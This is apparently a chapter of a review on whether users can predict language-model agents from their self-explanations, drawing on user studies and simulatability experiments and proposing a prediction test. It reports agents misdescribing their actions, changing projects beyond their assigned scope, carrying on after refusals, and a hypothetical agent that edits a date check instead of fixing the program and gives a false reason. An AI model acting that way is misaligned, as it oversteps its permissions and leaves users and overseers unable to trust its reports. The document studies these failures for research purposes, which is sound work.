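
The agents in these experiments moved tanks, cleared rubble or collected wood, and other programs supplied the explanations. Many agents used in 2026 are language models that write software, fill in web forms or prepare slides, and describe their own work as they go. Researchers have mostly asked users of these agents about their experience, or tested them on something other than predicting what the agent will do. The closest thing to a prediction test comes from experiments on how language models answer questions.

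### An agent that writes its own account

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and a record of what has happened so far, then writes its next action, such as a command to edit a file. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. In the terms used for the search-and-rescue grid, the state includes every file, web page and account the agent can reach, and the policy is the language model and its instructions. A long task can take hundreds of actions and several hours.

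The agent may also write out its reasoning before an action, ask for permission to run a command, and summarise its work at the end. Zhang and colleagues could measure how often their decision tree agreed with the agent, but there is no such tree here to compare with the agent's actions. The model writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, so they may be plausible without being faithful.

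This account also has to cover more than an explanation in the grid did. When the engineer stepped east, everyone could see the move, and only the reason was in doubt. Someone who leaves an agent to work for three hours relies on its account to learn what it did as well as why. Suppose the user asked it to make a program faster, and it reports that it halved the running time when it cut it by only a tenth. A user who read only the report would be wrong about what the agent had achieved.

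Users of language-model agents also use explanations differently. They approve or refuse actions beforehand and review the work afterwards, but rarely have to guess the agent's next move. Approval still involves a prediction, because someone who allows a command expects it to have a particular effect.

### Practitioners who understood their agents and doubted them

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and then surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agent behaved and 24.3% said they partly did. The interviewees were less sure, and almost half described partial or no understanding. One said they understood only the output and what they could observe.

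Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the survey respondents directly with the interviewees. Respondents picked from ready-made answers, while interviewees spoke for half an hour or more and may have discovered gaps in their knowledge while talking. The researchers also didn't check anyone's understanding against what the agents actually did, and they note that people usually overrate how well they understand a topic.

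In the same survey, 72 of the 115 respondents (62.6%) doubted actions that agents claimed to be taking. Since 84 (73.0%) reported full understanding, at least 41 must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent. One respondent understood the technical setup but still sometimes doubted that agents did what they claimed, which is reasonable if an agent's reports are sometimes false. The 73.0% figure therefore can't show by itself that practitioners are overconfident.

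Nearly three quarters of respondents review the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% look at its reasoning or logs. But of the 107 who answered the later questions, 42.1% sometimes cut this reading short or skip it because they are tired, pressed for time or faced with too much text. A third have become less careful about permission requests over time.

Some practitioners in the interviews had wrongly predicted what their agent would do. One approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. When the same person once refused several requests, the agent carried on without asking, and they couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Another practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too.

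These are individual stories from people who volunteered, but an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues cite, suggests that the problem is wider. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. In most cases where the agent overreached, the participant had explicitly approved the action.

### Four croissants in the cart

People can miss what an agent does even while they watch it. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, asked 14 employees of a technology company to design an agent that orders from a coffee chain's website. They then ran their agents using a real customer account, with the web page and the agent's messages side by side on the screen.

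Seven of the 14 participants missed quick actions and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One expected a single item in the cart and found four. Another had turned off the on-screen previews of the agent's actions and didn't realise that it had added four croissants.

Most participants relied mainly on the agent's written reasoning to find out what had gone wrong, but that reasoning could also mislead them. When one participant asked for a large latte, the agent added a medium one but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large. Participants could catch such an error if they checked the cart, which showed the result of the agent's action, much like the later picture in a state pair.

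Another participant mistook some of the agent's input for its reasoning. The agent received each web page partly as an accessibility tree, a text version of the page's structure. The participant read this text as the agent's reasoning and then described its earlier actions incorrectly. Participants in the grid studies could not have made this mistake, because the researchers showed them one clearly marked explanation at a time.

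Showing users less text was not always better. One of Liang's participants displayed only the names of the agent's actions and asked it to recommend items with oat milk. The agent opened one menu page after another, and the participant couldn't work out its strategy or judge whether it was working properly. Towers and colleagues' participants had similar trouble identifying an agent's goal from its next action alone. Another of Liang's participants found the agent's reasoning helpful after a decision but hard to use while the agent was running.

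Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people who were new to agents. Participants used two commercial products, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Manus produced a detailed log, but users found it hard to follow because the important steps were buried in dense text that all looked the same.

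Participants still rated both products highly for usability, with averages between 69.8 and 90.6 out of 100 depending on the task. The ratings reflected some failures, though, as Operator received the lowest average for making slides, where websites frequently blocked it.

During each session, the interviewer asked participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next. Shome and colleagues used the answers to study how people think about agents. If they had also compared participants' expectations with what the agent did next, they would have had a small test of how well participants could predict its behaviour.

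### Students who knew they understood less

Some agent users seem able to judge how much they understand, at least of the work the agent produced. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

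Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code from memory, apart from short extracts in some questions:

| Question about the student's code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions and other named parts does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would the website do if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

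Agent users did significantly worse on the first three. The second is the most striking, because guessing would be right half of the time.

Agent users could inspect each change and read a summary of it, and they still understood their code less. The summaries also show that a self-description can be only loosely connected to the work. A language model wrote them from the edited files and a list of changes, and its instructions were to write in the first person as if it had made the edits itself, so the "I" was a matter of style. The experiment can't show whether the summaries helped, because every agent user received them.

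The last row of the table fits the earlier evidence that people can predict behaviour without understanding it in other ways. Agent users often couldn't recognise their code, but they predicted what the website would do after a change about as well as chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves.

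Students' ratings of how well they understood their code accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores. This relationship is much stronger than the one Towers and colleagues found between confidence and accuracy in Ms. Pac-Man. The analysis pooled both groups, so part of the relationship may exist because agent users knew they had written little of the code. Even so, agent users were right to rate their understanding lower than the other group did.

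This result concerns students' understanding of the code, not of the agent's behaviour. A student may know exactly how the finished game works without being able to predict what the agent will do with the next request. One student's agent styled the game board although the task didn't call for it. To test understanding of the agent, the researchers could have asked students whether it would make a similar unrequested addition next time.

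### A more helpful explanation and the same plans

Zhang and colleagues' participants preferred a language model's text to a template and also made better predictions with it. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, found the same preference but no improvement in performance. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 goals, such as cooking dinner and taking the children to a match, and they could not all be met. Each goal was worth points, and participants tried to find the combination with the highest total.

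An algorithm worked out which goals conflicted, and participants could ask it questions about a plan. One group chose from fixed questions and received template answers. The other group could ask in their own words or pick suggested questions, and language models translated between these participants and the algorithm.

| | Template, 65 people | Language model, 66 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
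| Found the best plan | 9 people | 10 people |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness | Lower | Significantly higher |

The scores did not differ significantly. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the true difference probably lies between about 1.2 points in favour of the template and 1.8 points in favour of the language model, so a large benefit is unlikely.

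People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template showed no such pattern. The questions may have helped them, or more motivated people may have both asked more and planned better. The researchers didn't check whether the language model's summaries of the conflicts were correct. They also didn't include a group that got no explanations, because an earlier study had found that explaining conflicts between goals helped.

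The explanations described an algorithm's results rather than the language model's own choices, and the score measured the participants' plans. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the effect of fluent, conversational text, but does not show whether people can predict an agent's behaviour from what it writes about itself.

### Predicting a model from its stated reasons

Researchers have tested stated reasons more directly on language models that answer questions. They check whether a model's reason for one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability.

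*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging models' explanations of their own answers by their precision, which is how often a model's further answers match what people infer from the explanation. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanations in the experiments had low precision, and more plausible ones were not more precise.

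Results since then have been mixed. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. The researchers think the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. That makes sense, because a reader can apply the model's stated summarising method to a new article but can't guess which medical facts it will use next.

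*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also measured participants' confidence. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first after seeing only its original answer and then after also seeing its explanation. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Chance could easily explain a gain this small, and participants had also had more time to think before the second prediction.

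Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, and their participants' comments show that this was sometimes true. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide school lunches to eligible pupils, and a reader used this to work out how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. But people also changed correct predictions to wrong ones because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on the next answer. One reader saw an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous.

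Explanations helped far more when language models made the predictions than when people did. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. The models also had to judge whether they had enough information to infer an answer, so part of the gain may have come from attempting more predictions. On questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Researchers who replace human participants with language models could therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

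In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use. They searched tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the familiar names had evidently caused the error.

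In another case, a model that needed a file for its next action invented a file name because it had been instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing. A user who knew about the instruction could have prevented the error, but knowing only that the model sometimes invents file names wouldn't have been enough.

The researchers then asked language models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some received only the conversation, while others could also use tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the three tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

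Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts they hadn't seen in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results. All the predictors were models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could use either kind of answer.

### Which earlier results carry over

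The evidence that people overlook false statements applies best to language-model agents. In the grid studies, participants did not reliably mark hallucinations, and people working with web agents missed both wrong actions and wrong descriptions of actions. Those observations come from small groups without a comparison condition, so they can't show how often people miss such errors. Agents also give users more opportunities to miss something, because a false line may appear among hundreds of true ones.

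Explanations also raised confidence far more than accuracy in Hong and Roth's experiment, similar to the overconfidence in the goal-identification study. But their participants predicted single answers by GPT-4, not the work of an agent that can read files and change its approach after finding a mistake. The students in the coding study, by contrast, judged their own understanding fairly well, but they had just spent up to 50 minutes on the code and could see whether it worked. People who read an agent's reasons for a decision seldom get such clear feedback.

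The dense logs resemble the explanations in the tank game, where people who received 120 saliency maps ran out of time. Nobody has measured whether a shorter log would help users predict what current agents will do.

Zhang and colleagues' decision-path method has not been tested on language-model agents that describe their own work. It relies on a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, and nobody can write such a list for every file and web page an agent might encounter. It is also unknown whether users who are satisfied with an agent's account predict its behaviour better, and whether reading the account adds anything to what users learn from inspecting the finished work.

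### A prediction test for a coding agent

Researchers could answer these questions with a test much like those used for simpler agents. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that fails an automatic check of its dates. The agent changes the check instead of the program, and writes that it did so because the documentation specifies a different date format. Users would read this explanation, then see a new version of the task in which the documentation doesn't mention dates. They would predict whether the agent will change the check again or fix the program.

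This question is about the agent's next goal. Asking about its next command would be less useful, since the agent might open the same file first whether it plans to change the check or the program. Researchers can also establish the correct answer more easily than in many games, because the edited files show which one the agent changed.

A language-model agent may act differently each time, so researchers would have to run the new version repeatedly. To avoid repeating hours of work, they could save the agent's files and record just before the decision and restart from there. If the agent changes the check in a share q of the runs, and a user predicts a share p, the user's error is

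(p − q)²

If the agent changed the check in 27 of 30 runs with the original documentation and 25 of 30 without the passage about dates, the passage made little difference and the agent's stated reason was misleading. A user who believed that reason and predicted that the agent would change the check in 10% of runs without the passage would have a squared error of 0.54, compared with 0.001 for a user who ignored it and predicted 80%.

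One group should see only the changed files, a second the files and the agent's account, and a third the files and the account without the reasons. If the second group's predictions are no better than the third's, the stated reasons did not improve them. All three groups should also answer questions about what the agent did, because an account can describe the work accurately but give the wrong reasons, or the reverse.

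The same method would work for permission requests. Researchers could show users an agent's request to delete a folder and ask whether, if refused, the agent will stop, ask for something else, or look for another way to delete it. The researchers could then refuse the request in 30 copies of the task and count how often the agent does each. The practitioner whose agent carried on after several refusals would have needed to know how it responds to a refusal.

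Companies often update the models behind their agents, so researchers would have to use one fixed version throughout. They could then repeat the test on the next version to find out how much of what users had learned was still true.
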